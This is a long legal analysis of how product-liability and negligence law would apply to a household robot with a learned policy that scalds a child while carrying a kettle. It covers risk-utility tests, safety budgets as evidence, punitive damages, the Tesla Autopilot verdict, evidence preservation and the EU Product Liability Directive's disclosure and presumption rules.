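One alternative design would keep the robot from carrying kettles at all. Its feasibility is easy to prove, since 1X already restricts how its robots handle hot objects. The dispute is about usefulness, because courts count lost function against an alternative design. For an owner whose hands tremble, carrying hot water may be the robot's most valuable chore. If the owner carries the kettle instead, some children will still get scalded, and the expert has to subtract those injuries from the ones the design would prevent.

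#### Using the maker's own later fix

A company that retrains often may release a safer policy soon after an accident. Federal courts do not let a claimant use the new policy to prove a defect, but they do let the claimant use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the maker disputes that. California's courts allow it as evidence in strict-liability claims, so frequent updates would give a claimant there many alternative designs to cite.

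### The kettle sum

Suppose the child's lawyer chooses the policy that slows the robot near people, which prevents $1.8 million of harm a year. The old design is defective if the policy costs $25 per robot, or $1.25 million in all, but not if it costs $40, or $2 million. The child gets $60,000 at the lower cost and nothing at the higher one, although the robot, the scald and the maker's behaviour are the same.

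The comparison resembles Judge Learned Hand's formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that a barge owner is careless if he fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, or B < PL. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats the risk-utility test as the modern form of this rule, with the cost of safety features as B. For one kettle robot, slowing down lowers the yearly chance of an injury by 0.0006. Multiplying that by a loss of $60,000 gives $36, which is between the two prices.

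A court using the risk-utility test does not have to treat the result as final, and the parties can dispute each number. At $40 per robot, the slower policy breaks even if the average loss per injury is about $66,700. If the $60,000 covers only medical bills and lost earnings, a jury that adds $10,000 for pain would reverse the result.

The claimant also chooses which alternative design to propose, and a narrower one can make a stronger case. Suppose, as before, that 5,000 homes have small children and account for 25 of the 50 injuries. Slowing the robots only in those homes would cost $200,000 at the higher price and prevent 15 injuries, worth $900,000. The maker's design passed when compared with slowing the whole fleet, but it fails badly against this alternative. The child in the kettle case was a visitor, so the lawyer would need to propose a robot that slows down whenever it sees a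 child. The maker would point to the cost of making that detection reliable.

Even if the calculation favors the child, it establishes only that the design was defective. The child must also show that the better design would have prevented this scald. The slower policy prevents 60% of injuries on average, which is just over the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts. Many judges would hesitate to decide a case on that percentage alone, so the reconstruction of the accident would probably matter more.

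### Tesla, delivery robots and the cases so far

The closest American verdict concerns a Tesla driven with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. In April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, the driver, George McGee, bent down to look for his dropped phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

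In Benavides v. Tesla, the claimants argued for alternative designs that would have blocked Autopilot on roads like the one where the crash happened, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the car's lane. They could argue for the first two without showing how to retrain the network that steers the car. A lawyer suing over a household robot would probably also start with safeguards that don't require retraining.

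Tesla has appealed, with support from several business groups. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three features were not industry custom in 2019, that ordinary consumers did not expect them, and that wider automatic braking would have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there, risking rear-end collisions. The brief also relies on a Florida statute under which courts judge a product by what was known when it was made. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July, listed the appeal as pending.

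The phantom-braking argument would also apply to a kettle guard that stops for children who aren't there. Tesla's strongest point would be harder to apply, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was supposed to be watching the road, while the owner of the kettle robot had only told it to hurry.

Earlier cases produced little law because the parties settled. They include Nilsson v. General Motors, in which a self-driving test car struck a motorcyclist, and Huang v. Tesla, in which a driver died after his car steered into a highway barrier while on Autopilot. Dickinson cites both as evidence that design claims are difficult to make when the cause lies inside an opaque system.

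Delivery robots are closer to household robots in size and speed, and the people they hit are often bystanders, like the child. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, reports that in July 2026 an Arizona woman sued a food-delivery robot company, alleging that its robot struck her repeatedly, and a New Jersey man said he planned to sue Uber and an autonomous-vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him while he was cycling. Neither dispute appears to have produced a ruling on design.

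No American court seems to have decided yet whether a household robot running on a learned policy was defective. Stewart, writing in CLM in 2026, expects the first serious home-robot injury lawsuit to resemble the early Autopilot cases, with long fights over the company's data and a manufacturer that blames the owner.

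## Showing negligence, and how a written safety budget counts as evidence

A negligence claim is about the conduct of the people who made the robot, whereas a design-defect claim is mostly about the robot itself. In the kettle case, the child's lawyer would therefore ask what the maker's staff knew, what they did about it and who decided to send out the update. The claim succeeds if a reasonably careful robot company would have done more and that would have prevented the scald.

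Lawyers have reasons to bring a negligence claim even where strict liability is available. In Europe, national negligence law covers losses that the 2024 Directive leaves out, such as a ruined laptop that its owner used only for work. In the United States, evidence about the company's conduct can lead to punitive damages, which a jury awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

### Reasonable care from training to recall

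Courts have no checklist for judging companies that train robots, but American judges can apply Learned Hand's test to each decision the maker took, weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk of harm without it.

A careful developer lists the people and objects the robot will encounter, such as children and hot water, then checks that the training data include them. If the maker's data contained almost no scenes with children and nobody checked, that is good evidence of carelessness. If staff found the gap, collected what data they could and kept the robot away from hot drinks in the meantime, the record would show care even though the data were still limited. The kettle maker also needed to ask its model supplier about the original training data, because fine-tuning may not fill a gap in them.

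Testing a robot only in simulation is hard to defend. *Embodied AI* describes the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. Because the problem is documented, a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. But negligence law probably doesn't require the three million test hours needed to show that a robot meets the kettle budget. A much smaller test would have the robot carry lukewarm water past a child-sized dummy that moves into its path, a few hundred times. A maker that sold a kettle-carrying robot without doing something like this would have difficulty defending a negligence claim.

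A careful maker releases an update to a small share of its robots first. Suppose this maker had started with 2,500 robots. In 11 days they would have worked about 75,000 hours and, at the budgeted injury rate, would almost certainly have injured nobody. But if robots normally spill a drink once every thousand hours, the maker would expect about 75 spills in that time and would easily notice if there were 150. A staged release therefore protects people only if someone tracks frequent minor errors such as spills.

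Under the Restatement (Third), a seller must warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale if the risk is substantial and the seller can identify and reach the people concerned. A robot maker can reach almost every owner through an app. American courts have been much slower to require recalls, and the Restatement generally imposes a duty to recall only when a government agency orders a recall or the seller starts one and does it carelessly. That caution made sense for cars and toasters, but courts may come to expect more of a robot maker, which can switch off kettle-carrying on every robot overnight with little downside beyond annoying its customers.

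### Foreseeing the kind of accident

The maker may reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular movement. Its engineers knew that the fleet would injure about 50 people a year, but they didn't know which arm movements would cause the injuries or in which kitchens.

That reply usually fails, because a defendant only has to foresee the general kind of accident. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), British Post Office workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the resulting explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. Likewise, a scald is foreseeable when a robot carries a kettle near a child.

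However, a forecast helps a claimant more if it separates injuries by type. A forecast of "50 injuries" includes pinched fingers and falls as well as scalds, so it doesn't show which precaution was missing, and a claimant in negligence normally has to name that precaution. If the maker had estimated how many of the 50 would involve hot liquids, the child's case would be easier, because the estimate would show what the maker should have fixed. A maker that never made this breakdown has less written evidence against it, but the child's lawyer can argue that a careful company would have made one.

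An accident can also be foreseeable but so unlikely that failing to guard against it is not negligent. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball flew out of a cricket ground and hit a woman on the road. Balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords found that the club had not been negligent. Lord Reid thought that courts should consider only how likely and how serious such accidents were, not how difficult they were to prevent.

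The kettle maker could point out that each home has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury each year. But the cricket club ran one ground, while the maker has 50,000 robots and should expect about one injury a week. A court that weighs cost against risk gets the same answer from either figure, because the cost of the precaution grows with the fleet. A court that follows Lord Reid and asks only whether the risk was large enough could reach opposite results depending on which figure it uses.

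Juries seem to lean towards Lord Reid's view when the defendant is a company. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), the psychologist and law professor Christopher Brett Jaeger gave 209 people a version of the cricket case with a company as the defendant. Safety netting would have cost either $4 or $14,400, and the chance of somebody being hit within three years was either 1% or 40%. On an eight-point scale, people rated the company's negligence 7.2 on average when the chance was high and 6.5 when it was low. The cost of the netting made no reliable difference, though it did matter when the defendant was an individual cricket enthusiast.

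Jaeger's participants rated even the low-risk company well into the negligent half of the scale. The kettle robot's risk per home is lower still, about 0.3% over three years, but that may not help its maker much. The participants read a few hundred words online and didn't hear from lawyers or discuss the case with each other, so the size of these effects in a real trial is uncertain.

### What following a standard proves

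Following industry practice is evidence of care but doesn't rule out negligence. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard a weather warning, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

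Ignoring a standard is usually stronger evidence of negligence than following one is of reasonable care. If the standard is part of a safety statute or regulation, many American courts treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law adopts them, so a maker can explain why it departed from one, but cost alone is not a sufficient reason.

Makers of household robots have few standards or customs to follow. The current ISO 13482 predates learned policies of this kind, so complying with it shows care over matters such as emergency stops but almost nothing about training data. With so few companies in the market, industry custom may be only what two or three competitors do. If others follow 1X in restricting hot objects, the kettle maker will look like the exception.

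Jurors may give comparisons with other makers more weight than judges do. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) reports four experiments on how ordinary people decide whether someone behaved reasonably. Their answers depended consistently on what other people do in the same situation and never on whether the precaution was worth its cost. This favors a maker that follows common practice, even if that practice is careless.

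Regulatory compliance can also protect a company from punitive damages. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes a Texas case in which a jury awarded punitive damages against Ford over a seat-belt part that let a passenger slide out of position in a crash. An appeals court overturned the award because the part was consistent with what the federal regulator had found acceptable.

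### Comparing the robot with a careful person

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposed that a supplier who shows that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person should face negligence instead of strict liability. The court would then judge the machine's conduct, not the company's, by comparing what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. If the machine did worse, the supplier would pay. The aim is to encourage companies to automate tasks where machines prevent accidents.

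The robot's maker would therefore have to prove that its robots injure fewer people than careful adults do in the same chores. If it failed, strict liability would apply as before. If it succeeded, it would escape liability only for accidents that a careful person could also have had. A careful adult holding a full kettle would not swing round towards a six-year-old, so the scalded child would probably still win.

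Abbott's proposal is hard to apply because nobody has a good figure for how often people injure others per hour of housework, and the figure would depend on whether it includes drunk and exhausted people. The proposal could also leave an injured person worse off than a defect claim would. The maker owes nothing for an accident that a careful person might also have had, even if a better policy would have prevented it.

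Abbott argues that the standard should rise once machines are safer than people and practical to use, so that courts judge people by what a machine would have done. That is plausible for lorry drivers. In a kitchen, it would mean that a parent who scalds a child while making tea by hand could be negligent for not using a robot, and few juries would accept that.

Negligence can also be hard to show when people and robots act together. Negligence law assumes that people can foresee the consequences of what they do. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that someone who relies on an AI system often can't foresee its particular mistakes, because the system may work from patterns that no person can see or check. He adds that people have limited attention for supervising a machine, that software brings security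 weaknesses into activities that had none, and that errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others. As a result, people could be hurt even though no user was careless.

This is a serious problem for applying Abbott's proposal to household robots. The owner who told the robot to hurry might have expected it to be clumsy but not to turn suddenly. If the court excuses the owner for that reason, and excuses the maker because a careful person might also have spilled the water, the child gets no compensation from either. Selbst's argument is a weaker excuse for makers, who have fleet data and can foresee the rate of errors even when they can't foresee the next one.

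### The budget as evidence for both sides

A maker that trains its policy with a safety limit has to write that limit down as a number, because the training program needs one. The kettle maker's files would contain the limit, the target of one injury per million hours and probably some emails about both. American courts generally let a claimant use a company's own documents against it. The next section covers how the child's lawyer gets them.

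The maker would present the budget as proof of care, arguing that the company measured the risk, set a limit, tested against the limit and kept to it. It would add that a company with no budget would not have known even roughly how many people its robots were hurting each year.

The child's lawyer would multiply the same rate by 50 million hours and tell the jury that the company planned for 50 injured people. The document also proves that the company knew about the risk, which is often the hardest thing for a claimant to prove. If it mentions the slower policy, it also shows that the company knew how to prevent 30 of those injuries and decided not to.

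Both readings are accurate. Which one prevails should depend on whether the limit was reasonable, which the budget alone can't show. A limit of one injury per million hours is careless if a $25 change would lower it to 0.4 and there is no good reason to refuse it. The limit may be reasonable if no practical change would lower it.

The budget does not make the scald a deliberate injury, even though the maker was nearly certain that somebody would get hurt. American law can treat near-certain harm as intended, but the Restatement (Third) would limit this to cases where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small group, will be harmed. Without that limit, every railway and building firm that can predict its accident rate would be liable for deliberate injury.

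### Punitive damages and the Pinto memo

In California, a claimant must prove "oppression, fraud or malice" by clear and convincing evidence to get punitive damages, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains. The California Supreme Court held in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, that consciously disregarding probable danger can amount to malice, even without intent to harm. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it, which an executive's signature on a safety budget may prove.

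The best-known example is the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). A 1972 Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, disfiguring burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. The appeal court relied on Ford's crash tests of the car and on a list of fixes that would have cost a few dollars each, and described Ford's choice as "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

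People usually connect the case with the "Pinto memo", in which Ford staff compared the cost of preventing fires with the value of the lives saved. They estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 burn deaths and a similar number of serious burns, and they valued each death at $200,000. The benefits came to just under $50 million and the costs to $137.5 million, so the change did not look worthwhile.

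The popular account of the memo is wrong in several ways. The memo was about fires in rollovers, while the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it in response to a proposed federal safety rule, and it covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks, far more than the Pintos on the road. It didn't compare the price of fixing the Pinto with the price of settling lawsuits from Pinto victims. The story has stuck, though. Robert MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* says that Ford rejected an $11 alteration to each Pinto although it expected this to prevent almost two hundred burn deaths.

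The memo's main weakness was the $200,000 value it put on each death. Viscusi compares that figure with the typical compensation paid to a victim's family, which mostly replaces lost income and is a poor measure of what people would pay to avoid dying in a fire. The federal regulator had published nearly the same figure in 1972. But the memo's conclusion depended on it, because the change would have been worth making at any value above about $690,000 per death.

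Later juries punished other companies for similar calculations. Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors (GM), calculated in 1973 that preventing all fuel-fed fires was worth about $2.20 per new car, again valuing each death at $200,000. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car and awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. A South Carolina jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost 50 cents more per vehicle. Courts later cut the GM award and threw out the Chrysler one, as is common with awards of this size.

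For the kettle maker, a single punitive award would probably be modest. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Nine times the compensation for a $60,000 injury is $540,000. But the maker injures about 50 people a year. If all of them won that much on top of compensation, the yearly bill would rise from $3 million to $30 million, and the slower policy would cost far less by comparison. Most European countries don't award punitive damages at all, so there the budget matters mainly as evidence of carelessness or a defect.

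### Viscusi's mock jurors

The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that juries were punishing companies for weighing the cost of safety against lives at all. He tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a case in which a car's electrical system had caused fatal burns. The company had rejected a safer design that would have prevented ten deaths. The design would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in all, which is $4 million per life saved. Participants learned that the victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the design. They then decided whether to add punitive damages and how much.

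A sequel with 206 people added two more versions. The main results, from Viscusi's later summary, were these:

| What participants read about the company | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| It weighed costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It did the same at $3 million, the federal regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
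| Sequel: an engineer did an analysis, but the company didn't use it | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: it explained how similar analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The $10 million result is the most troubling. That company received the heaviest punishment even though it valued lives as the government did and the safer design was not worth its cost by that measure. Viscusi attributes this to people treating the $3 million as a starting point and going higher to send a message.

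Other researchers accept the results more readily than the explanation. Viscusi attributed part of the reaction to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an accident was more predictable than it was. MacCoun objects that every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight can't explain why some versions drew larger awards than others. He thinks people may have different values from economists and dislike seeing a company trade lives for money. If so, explaining the arithmetic better won't remove that dislike.

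The most direct challenge to Viscusi's study came from Baron and Gurmankin's *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers*. They noted that almost everyone in Viscusi's study wanted to punish the company whatever it had done, which left little room for an analysis to help. They asked 95 people to compare two companies or agencies that had made the same decision about a car safety device. One had looked only at the cost, while the other had also found out how many injuries the device would prevent. People trusted the second more. When both had left the device out, people made the second pay each victim less, an average of $440,000 against $504,000 for the first. Trust rose further if the second had compared the device with other safety measures and acted on the result.

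Differences in design help reconcile the two studies. Baron and Gurmankin's careful company calculated the cost of preventing each injury and compared it with the cost for other devices, without putting a price on a life. Its rival was openly indifferent to the benefits, while Viscusi's company without an analysis at least believed that the risk was small. Viscusi's participants also judged one company at a time, as a real jury does. His result is therefore the better guide to how a jury will react to a price on an injury, while Baron and Gurmankin's suggests how to write an analysis without one.

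Viscusi's participants also answered alone, whereas real juries deliberate, which may lead to worse outcomes for companies. In a larger set of experiments that Feigenson reviews in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, group deliberation made punitive awards larger and more variable.

### Setting a budget the maker can defend

Everything above suggests that a safety budget helps its author only if the reasoning behind it would seem reasonable to an outsider. The maker first has to choose a comparator, the thing it claims the robot is as safe as. "Safer than a person" is a weak choice unless the person and the robot are doing the same task. Suppose a fleet averages one injury per million hours, but half of its injuries happen in the 2% of hours that involve hot liquids. The rate while carrying hot liquids would then be 25 per million hours. The maker needs to compare that figure with the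 rate for adults carrying kettles, because the fleet average includes low-risk work such as folding towels.

The maker then needs to estimate the cost of the next safety step, even if it expects to reject that step. At $25 per robot, the slower policy costs about $42,000 for each injury it prevents, and at $40 it costs about $67,000. The maker can compare these figures with what it already pays to prevent injuries in other ways. If it puts a dollar value on an injury, it shouldn't use expected settlements, as the car makers' memos did, because the amount people would pay to avoid a risk is usually much higher.

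Mild and severe harm need separate limits, since a single count doesn't show how serious the injuries are. The limit for permanent injuries might be one per 100 million hours, which for this fleet means one every two years. No test before release could confirm such a low rate, so the maker has to say so and explain what it will monitor instead, such as spills within a metre of a person.

The file should also record the options the maker rejected and why. Showing that an option would cause other injuries, or that the same money prevented more harm elsewhere, is a better reason than cost alone. The reasons should address visitors and children separately, because they bear the risk without getting the benefit of the robot.

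A safety budget should include a trigger for stopping, because without one it only forecasts injuries. At the budgeted rate, the kettle fleet would cause about four injuries in 30 days, and ten or more would happen by chance in only about 1% of 30-day periods. If the true rate had tripled, the count would reach ten almost 80% of the time. Ten injuries in 30 days is therefore a sensible threshold for withdrawing an update. A single severe injury should prompt a review whatever the count. The maker should revise the budget after each review and keep the old version.

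Here is a bad entry for the version of the kettle case in which the slower policy costs $40 per robot:

> Our injury budget is 1 per million hours, or about 50 injuries a year. Slow mode would cut that to 20 a year, but it costs $2.0m against $1.8m in payouts. The difference is marginal, but slow mode isn't worth it, so we should ship without it.

Every number in the safety budget is correct, but the author values a burned child at the size of the settlement and treats 30 preventable injuries as negligible. Even the word "marginal" is dangerous. Ford staff used it in the economist's sense of "additional", and it helped make the company look callous to a Georgia court.

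A good entry could record the same decision:

> We expect about 50 injuries a year at the current speed setting. This is a ceiling for the next 12 months, and we intend to lower it. Slowing the robots near people should prevent about 30 injuries, at roughly $67,000 per injury prevented. We spent this year's money first on softer arm covers, which prevent an injury for about $20,000. We have not yet adopted the slower setting because it keeps hot containers near people for longer, and we do not know whether that causes new spills. We will know after a trial that ends on 1 March. We count injuries to children and visitors separately. If there are ten injuries in 30 days, or one serious scald, we will suspend the handling of hot liquids by every robot the same day.

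The maker's written explanation helps only if it is true. The child's lawyer will ask for the trial data and check whether anyone was ready to suspend anything. A jury might still decide that the robot shouldn't have carried kettles until the trial was over, and that would be a fair criticism. In the $25 version, no wording would protect the maker, because the file would show that it rejected a precaution worth more than it cost.

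A maker should not expect a safety analysis to make jurors more lenient. In the version of Viscusi's experiment most favourable to the company, 76% of participants still wanted to punish it, and the median award was the same as for the company that had done no analysis.

### The temptation not to measure

A lawyer who reads those results might advise the maker to write nothing down. Viscusi thinks American car companies drew roughly that lesson. GM told its staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports, and it classed a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience. The 315-page report of GM's internal investigation mentioned no safety study of the switch. GM initially counted 13 deaths, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. At the $9.1 million per life that the US Department of Transportation then used, even 13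 deaths came to $118 million, more than the estimated $100 million cost of a recall. Viscusi admits that nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits caused the silence.

Failing to measure a risk is a poor defence. A company is negligent if it should have known about a danger, so not measuring can itself be careless. In Viscusi's study, 85% of participants punished the company that had done no analysis, though with a smaller award than when a company had done one. Robot makers have even less reason to avoid measurement, because without a measured rate of harm they can't train a robot to stay within a limit or notice that an update has gone wrong.

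Viscusi proposes a safe harbour for documented analysis. If a rejected feature had failed the cost-benefit test, a company that followed the federal government's method, including its value for a life, could show the analysis to the jury, but the claimant could not introduce it. If the feature had passed and the company had still left it out, the analysis would get no protection. In a stronger version, companies would file their analyses with a regulator for approval, and approval could become a defence to negligence claims.

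The idea needs some changes for household robots. The federal figures are best developed for deaths, while most robot injuries will be burns, bruises and broken bones. The protection would also hide the maker's knowledge from the injured person, who may have no other way to learn that a slower policy existed. A narrower rule seems better. The claimant could use the analysis to show what the maker knew and which options it had, but the jury could not award punitive damages merely because the maker had done the analysis. To qualify, the maker would have to file the budget with a safety agency before release and later report how the injuries its robots caused compare with the budget.

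Courts could also try to change how juries handle the evidence, but mock jurors in Viscusi (2002) were unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions. Leaving punitive damages to judges might help. In Viscusi (2000), *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible citizens did. Lempert criticised a similar earlier study in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. According to MacCoun, Lempert thinks that study's data show judges and jurors are about equally prone to hindsight bias.

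## Proving what the robot did: logs, disclosure and presumptions

The child's family in the kettle case starts with only the burn and the memories of whoever was in the kitchen as evidence. Almost all the other evidence a court would want is in the robot, which is in someone else's home, or on the maker's servers. Claims over a defect and claims over carelessness both depend on getting that data before it is lost.

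### What to preserve, and who has it

| Evidence | What it can show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera video and sound | Where the child stood and what the owner said | Robot, maker's servers |
| Joint positions, motor commands, touch signals | The arm's speed, the kettle's angle, any collision | Robot |
| Output of the software that detects people | When the robot registered the child | Robot, maker's servers |
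| Policy version and the random numbers it used | Which network moved the arm, and whether engineers can repeat its calculation | Maker |
| Remote-operator sessions | Whether anyone was steering or watching | Maker or its contractor |
| Update records and spill reports from the fleet | What changed 11 days earlier, and whether spills rose | Maker |
| The robot, the kettle and its lid | Hardware faults, how full the kettle was | Host family |

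Some of this evidence will not last long. A robot that films all day soon fills its storage and overwrites old recordings. The next update replaces the network that caused the accident. The child's lawyer should write to the maker, the operator company and the host family within days, asking them to keep everything. The hosts should stop using the robot and decline updates. Because they lease the robot, the maker may ask for it back, but they should not return it until both sides have inspected it.

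Under European data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, including video, and the company normally has a month to respond. The Court of Justice held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient could use this right to get dental records for a claim against the dentist. The child's parents could likewise ask the robot maker for the footage before suing.

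A request alone may not be enough to obtain data. After the crash that led to the Benavides verdict against Tesla, the company told the claimants that it did not have key data from the car. A specialist working for the claimants later recovered the data from a chip in the wreck. Tesla denied hiding it.

### Why rerunning the scene can mislead

Putting the same robot back in the same kitchen may well not reproduce what it did, because many policies choose their movements partly by chance. Agia describes policies that choose a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, then use new observations to choose another sequence, so a small difference early on changes what the cameras record next.

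With complete logs, engineers can feed the recorded images and random numbers back through the same network. This should produce nearly the same commands, which confirms that the network's output caused the movement. It doesn't show how likely the movement was or whether another version of the network would have produced it.

An expert can test whether an update to the robot's policy caused a scald by simulating the scene many times with slight variations, such as the child standing a few centimetres to one side or a little more water in the kettle. Suppose the updated policy scalds the simulated child in 30 of 1,000 runs and the previous version does so in 2. The updated policy's true scald rate in scenes like this is then probably between 2% and 4%. The previous version causes 28 fewer scalds, so there is roughly a 93% chance that the update caused the real one. Using the least favourable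 end of the statistical range for each version lowers that chance to about 67%, which is still enough for a civil court if the simulation is accurate.

The parties should agree on the range of variations before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, a maker could dilute the result by including hundreds of scenes with the child on the far side of the room. Even 1,000 runs without a scald show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

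A 3% rate can also fit within the maker's safety budget. At that rate, about 1,700 such scenes a year would produce all 50 of the fleet's injuries.

### What failure detectors can add to the record

A monitor that runs alongside the policy could log a warning as soon as something starts to go wrong. Agia's monitor, Sentinel, compares successive plans. If a robot plans sixteen steps, carries out eight and plans again, the two plans overlap for eight steps, and a large difference between them there suggests erratic behaviour. A vision-language model also checks the video for signs that the robot has stalled or wandered off. Together, the two methods caught more than 97% of failures in simulated and real tests, without needing examples of failure beforehand.

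In those tests, failure meant that the robot didn't complete its task, so a robot that scalded a child on the way to setting the kettle on the table would have counted as a success. The plan comparison would also fail to detect a harmful movement if the policy chose it consistently.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) addresses part of the problem of proving what a robot did. According to the paper, monitors that track only the robot's motion can't tell whether it is holding the wrong object. The paper's monitor tracks the objects in a scene and the distances between them, and compares these with demonstrations of the task done properly. It flagged a misplaced cup even though the robot's movements looked normal. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the monitor's better version scored 0.68 and 0.64 on two sets of tasks, against 0.22 and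 0.33 for the best existing methods.

It would provide poor evidence in the kettle case, though. Rolland and colleagues excluded tasks with liquids, and their monitor follows only the centre of each object, so a kettle tipping on the spot would look much like a level one. It also tracks only the objects that matter to the task, so it would probably miss a child who walks in.

A warning logged just before an accident would still be fairly strong evidence, though the absence of one would prove very little. At one of its settings, the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal moments, so a warning at that point is unlikely to be a coincidence. But if a robot runs for 1,000 hours a year, the same rate means 2 to 30 hours of false alarms, and a maker could reasonably say that it can't investigate them all.

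Agia also describes a method for tracing a policy's successes and failures to particular recordings in its training data. He built it to help developers choose better data, but a claimant's expert could use it to request specific recordings instead of the whole collection.

### Getting the evidence under Article 9

Under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A hospital record, proof that the robot was in the house and one adult's account of the accident should be enough for the child. The order covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal". According to the recitals, the maker may also have to compile what it has into new documents. The court can require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a hard drive of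 unlabelled joint angles would not be enough.

Either side can request disclosure, so the maker can ask for the family's phone videos. The court must limit any disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

The learned policy will be the hardest item to get, because the network's weights are probably the maker's most valuable trade secret. Article 9 does not exempt trade secrets, but the court must consider the maker's interest and can protect the material, for example by restricting who sees it or who attends the hearing. An independent expert should probably run the simulations on the maker's own computers and report the results, since the family only needs to know what the network does.

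The Directive leaves some details to national law, including how specific a disclosure request must be and what third parties have to hand over. Both matter here because the family may not know which logs exist, and a contractor that runs the remote sessions may not be a defendant.

Countries are implementing the Directive's disclosure rules differently. Germany's bill included all of them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). Belgium's government has acknowledged that the Directive goes beyond Belgium's existing rules on producing documents, as Lanphear and colleagues report. Sweden's draft law, Regeringen's *En ny produktansvarslag* (2026), added no disclosure rules, because the government thinks Swedish procedure already complies. In Sweden, a party has to identify the document it wants and what the document would prove, and a court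 orders disclosure of a trade secret only for exceptional reasons. These requirements look stricter than those in Article 9, and a robot case could well test whether they comply.

### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lists situations in which the court must presume part of the case, treating that part as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

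#### Withheld evidence and broken safety rules

A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. In the Swedish draft, the presumption applies when the defendant disobeys a court order. The rule works well against a maker that refuses to hand over its logs. Its effect is less clear if the robot overwrote the logs before anyone asked for them, because evidence that no longer exists is hardly at the maker's disposal.

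The second presumption closes part of that gap. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Under the recitals, lacking a legally required logging function counts as such a breach. But few logging requirements apply to household robots yet. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed this requirement, among others. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons for the delay.

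The Machinery Regulation applies sooner. Any robot it covers that has self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. Their stated purpose is to let authorities check compliance, so a maker might argue that injured people have no right to the records. That argument seems weak against a court order under Article 9, but no court has dealt with it.

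#### Whether a smooth movement can be an obvious malfunction

A court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A learned robot can cause harm without appearing to malfunction. For example, its arm might swing round at normal speed, under steady control, and tip hot water over a child.

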